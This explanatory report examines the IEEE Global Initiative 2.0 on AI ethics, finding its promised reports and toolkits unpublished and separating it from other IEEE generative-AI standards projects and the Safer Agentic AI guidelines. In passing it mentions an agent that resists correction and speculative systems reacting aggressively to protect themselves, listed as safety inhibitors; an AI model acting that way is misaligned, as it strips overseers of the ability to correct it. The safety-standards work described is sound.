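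Names can also mislead, because IEEE SA has used "The IEEE Global Initiative on..." for separate activities on trust technology and on the ethics of extended reality. By November 2026, IEEE SA had relabelled the trust activity a "Global Collaborative", but the old name remains in older documents. Searching by activity number is therefore more reliable than searching by title.

Being on IEEE SA's list of current activities does not show that a group is working. The November list included activities on AI for cities and on pandemic surveillance, although IEEE SA had recorded both as withdrawn in March 2024.

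### The promised outputs

None of the five promised outputs passes the test. The table gives their status on 22 October 2026.

| Promise | Status | What IEEE shows on the initiative's page |
|---|---|---|
| "Beyond Risk Framing" report | Not found | A plan to work on it, with no draft or date |
| Standards for generative AI | Not found | A plan for a subgroup to explore them, with no proposal |
| Toolkits | Not found | A plan to develop them, with no titles |
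| AI Safety Champions | Not found | A plan to set up the community, with no members |
| IEEE 7000 series campaign | Not found | A plan to promote the series, with no events or materials |

Work may be under way on any of these, but IEEE has not published anything that would show it. On the group's own site in July 2026, IEEE also described the report as future work and posted no documents. A search for the report by title finds no published copy. The other four promised items have no titles to search for, so a finished toolkit could exist under a name that does not mention the initiative.

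The lack of evidence matters more for some promises than for others. A subgroup could reasonably spend a year comparing existing standards before publishing anything. But an awareness campaign isn't working if outsiders can't find it, and champions can't do much for people who can't look them up. The report, planned since 2023, is also slow compared with the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, which took eight months.

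ICCom's minutes show when some other groups finish, but they don't supply the missing information about the initiative. In December 2024, for example, IEEE SA noted that a research group on AI in defence had completed its deliverables, and in June 2025 it noted the same of a group on mental healthcare. The Global Initiative is not on the December 2024 agenda or the 2025 agendas. But both of those groups were closing, and a group that finished one report and carried on might not be mentioned.

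### Generative AI projects at other committees

Readers who know the initiative's aims might assume that several IEEE standards projects on generative AI safety came from it. Five are especially easy to confuse with its work.

| Project | Subject | Approved | Sponsor | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3395 | Safeguards and controls for AI models | 21 September 2023 | C/AISC | Open in April 2026 |
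| P3396 | Defining and evaluating AI risk, safety, trustworthiness and responsibility | 21 September 2023 | C/AISC | Working group still drafting in October 2026 |
| P3462 | Protecting children from sexual abuse involving generative AI | 21 March 2024 | C/AISC | Open in November 2025 |
| P3511 | Managing the risks of generative AI | 11 December 2024 | C/AISC | Open in October 2026 |
| P3953 | Safety and reliability of large language models | 12 February 2026 | Social Implications of Technology Standards Committee | Open in 2026 |

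According to IEEE SA's *Standard for the Implementation of Safeguards, Controls, and Preventive Techniques*, P3395 covers malicious use, an AI race, risks within organisations and "rogue" AIs. The working group is to define the terms and set out a strategy for reducing the risks.

IEEE SA intends P3462 for both open and closed models, whether they produce text, images, video or audio. P3511, the *Standard for Risk Management Guidelines for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, is more about management. Its stated aim is to help organisations define, evaluate and treat the risks they face when developing or using generative AI.

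P3396 was still at the pre-draft stage in June 2025, according to AI Standards Hub's *Recommended Practice for Defining and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk, Safety, Trustworthiness*, nearly two years after IEEE approved the project.

The sponsor does not show whether a project began in the Global Initiative, because another committee would normally sponsor the project even if it had. Approval dates are more helpful. IEEE approved P3395 and P3396 six months before ICCom reviewed the initiative's 2024 renewal, and P3462 five days before, so these projects are unlikely to have come from the subgroup that the relaunched initiative promised. P3511 and P3953 are recent enough to have come from it, but IEEE does not mention the initiative in its description of P3511, and no available document connects the initiative with P3953.

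P3953 comes closest to the initiative's stated aims, because the working group is to specify where in a system developers can intervene to keep a language model safe and predictable. But IEEE SA excludes deliberate misuse, including disinformation campaigns, from the project's scope, so it will not address one of the problems that IEEE called most urgent when it relaunched the initiative.

C/AISC also has its own subgroup for this technology. According to IEEE SA's *Generative AI and Foundation Model Subcommittee*, the subgroup is responsible for coordinating standards on large models, including their data, security and use in fields such as finance and medicine. Its members include people from Alibaba, Intel, Lenovo and SenseTime, and IEEE SA names a contact for project proposals. The Global Initiative's subgroup has no published members, contact or proposals. Any IEEE standard on language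 models in the next few years is more likely to come from the C/AISC subcommittee.

White papers need the same care, because they are a typical product of Industry Connections groups but standards working groups write them too. *AI Horizon Scanning, White Paper p3395, IEEE-SA. Part I* (Cortês, Liddle and colleagues, 2024) is the first in a series meant to inform the P3395 standard. It belongs to the P3395 working group, which Marina Cortês chairs, and not to the Global Initiative, although its title might suggest an IEEE SA report on the future of AI. The abstract gives the project number as "p3995", so a search for the correct number could miss it.

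### Separate activities on agents, trust and flourishing

Three other Industry Connections activities cover subjects that a reader might expect the Global Initiative to cover. Each has its own charter, and no public document makes any of them part of IC16-002.

The activity on AI agents is called Agentic AI Definitions, Architectures, and Systems. It aims to develop a consensus-based approach organised around those three areas, according to IEEE SA's *Welcome to the Industry Connections Program*. This is useful groundwork because two companies can mean different things by "agent", and a common definition would help a standards group decide which products its rules cover. Developers would still need guidance on how to make an agent safe.

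In spring 2026, IEEE approved a new activity called New Foundations of Trust in Digital Communication, Interactions, and Transactions, numbered IC26-004, in the same list as the Global Initiative's renewal. The list gives only the activity's title, which suggests work on how people and organisations can rely on each other online. The activity is not a subgroup of the initiative, since the two have separate numbers and IEEE classed the activity as new and the initiative as a renewal. It is also separate from the older activity on trust technology, IC22-011.

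The flourishing activity has the strongest historical connection. It began in 2020 as a programme on AI and well-being, numbered IC20-007, and in June 2025 ICCom recommended adding "flourishing" to its name. IEEE SA's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* describes its purpose as continuing IEEE's earlier work on well-being, including IEEE 7010 and the well-being chapter of *Ethically Aligned Design*, both of which came out of the 2016 initiative. IEEE SA does not mention the Global Initiative 2.0 there.

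This division of labour may explain why well-being no longer appears in the public summary of the Global Initiative's charter. The flourishing group wants AI developers to measure effects that accuracy and speed do not capture, such as those on mental health, trust in institutions and the environment. It plans to recommend indicators, write practical guides and propose extensions to IEEE 7010. Some of those guides could closely resemble the Global Initiative's promised toolkits, so readers should check the activity number before crediting one to the Initiative.

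### The Safer Agentic AI guidelines

It is harder to tell whether the initiative produced a set of guidelines from 2024, because the people who led the work have well-known IEEE connections. Nell Watson, an engineer and AI ethicist, and Ali Hessami, who chaired the IEEE 7000 working group, led a volunteer group of 25 experts that met 26 times to discuss the safety of AI agents. By agents they meant systems that can pursue goals and take a series of actions on their own.

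The group set out to list every factor that might make an agent safer or less safe. It called the helpful factors "drivers" and the harmful ones "inhibitors", weighted each by importance, and divided the larger ones into smaller parts. It then turned the factors into mandatory or recommended duties for six kinds of duty holder (the people and organisations responsible for a system). *Safer Agentic AI Foundations* (2024), an early outline by the Agentic AI Safety Experts Focus Group, contains eight main drivers and seven main inhibitors.

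Goal alignment has the greatest weight among the drivers. The group divided it into eight parts, including whether people can see an agent's goals, whether they can correct them and whether the training data suits them. It also listed four inhibitors, such as an agent that resists correction and circumstances that change until the original goal no longer makes sense.

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to order supplies and has told it to cut costs. During an outbreak, the staff want it to avoid shortages instead. Under the part of goal alignment that the group calls "goal adjustability", the developer could have a duty to let authorised staff change the goal while the agent is working. The evidence might be a test record showing that the agent received the new goal, dropped its plan to run down the stock and ordered more masks. An assessor could check that record without deciding whether the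 agent is "aligned" in general.

The Global Initiative's toolkits would need this kind of detail, but the weights are less exact than they look. The group worked from first principles, so the weights reflect its members' judgement, not data on how often agents fail in each way. Some entries are speculative, including one about future systems that might suffer and react aggressively to protect themselves.

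The outline fails the authorship test. In their covering letter, Hessami and Watson present it as the work of their own focus group and do not mention IEEE. They give private contact addresses and promise to release the guidelines under a Creative Commons licence. They also write that they used the same process for earlier standards and certifications. These probably include CertifAIEd, which Hessami helped to design. A shared process would explain why the guidelines look like IEEE work.

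Later evidence conflicts on how closely the guidelines are tied to IEEE. They grew into a book, *Safer Agentic AI*, which was on sale from the commercial publisher Kogan Page by spring 2026. On the book's website, Watson and Hessami credit the framework to their "Community of Practice" and name 34 contributors. But Watson's biography there describes her as chair of "IEEE's Agentic AI Expert Focus Group", which is almost the name the group used in 2024. Hessami's biography at CPDP instead connects his guidelines on agents with a "Universal Ethics Community of Practice on AI" and lists his IEEE posts separately.

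The focus group may therefore have had some connection with IEEE, but that would not make its guidelines a product of the Global Initiative, which neither biography mentions. The book also suggests that the guidelines were independent of the initiative, because IEEE owns the copyright in what an Industry Connections group produces. By then the framework had a ninth driver, on responsible governance, in addition to the original eight.

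A company building agents may well find the guidelines useful, but it should judge them as the work of the experts who wrote them and should not tell customers that it follows IEEE guidance.

### Credit for IEEE's wider work

IEEE has achieved much more in AI standards than the initiative has. IEEE SA's *IEEE Standards Commitment to Advancing AI Governance Includes Impactful Contributions* (July 2025) announced that the new International AI Standards Exchange included more than 100 of its AI-related standards. The Exchange is a central collection meant to help governments and developers find standards. A standard's inclusion does not show that anyone uses it or that it works.

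IEEE SA credited the contribution to its whole portfolio. It highlighted the IEEE 7000 series, *Ethically Aligned Design*, CertifAIEd and a programme for policymakers, but did not name the Global Initiative 2.0. Some standards in IEEE's AI portfolio are older than the 2016 initiative. *IEEE portfolio of AIS technology and impact standards and standards projects* includes two from 2015, one on a shared vocabulary for robotics and one on the maps that robots use to navigate.

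The 2016 initiative deserves a small part of the credit. Even if IEEE had finished all eleven original P7000 projects and put them all in the Exchange, they would make up at most about a tenth of the total.

IEEE SA also said in the announcement that *Ethically Aligned Design* informed the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and parts of the United Nations' Global Digital Compact. If so, that is a more important achievement than a place in a collection. But this is IEEE's own account, and an acknowledgement from the OECD or the UN would be stronger evidence. Any credit would go to the 2016 initiative, not to anything written since the relaunch.

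### Reviews of the initiative

According to IEEE SA, a UN advisory body recognised IEEE and its AI standards in a 2024 report, which led to the creation of the Exchange. This recognition was for IEEE more broadly and is not an assessment of the Global Initiative. An independent reviewer would have little to assess until the initiative publishes something.

The closest thing to a review in IEEE's own records is ICCom's 2024 discussion of the vague deliverables. ICCom is part of IEEE SA, so this was not an outside opinion. IEEE may have tightened the charter in response, but it had not added any such changes to the public summary by October 2026.

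The minutes of ICCom's March 2026 meeting are the best place to look, but IEEE SA had not posted any 2026 minutes by May. In 2024, IEEE SA linked a status report beside the renewal, and a new report should show whether the initiative has finished anything since.
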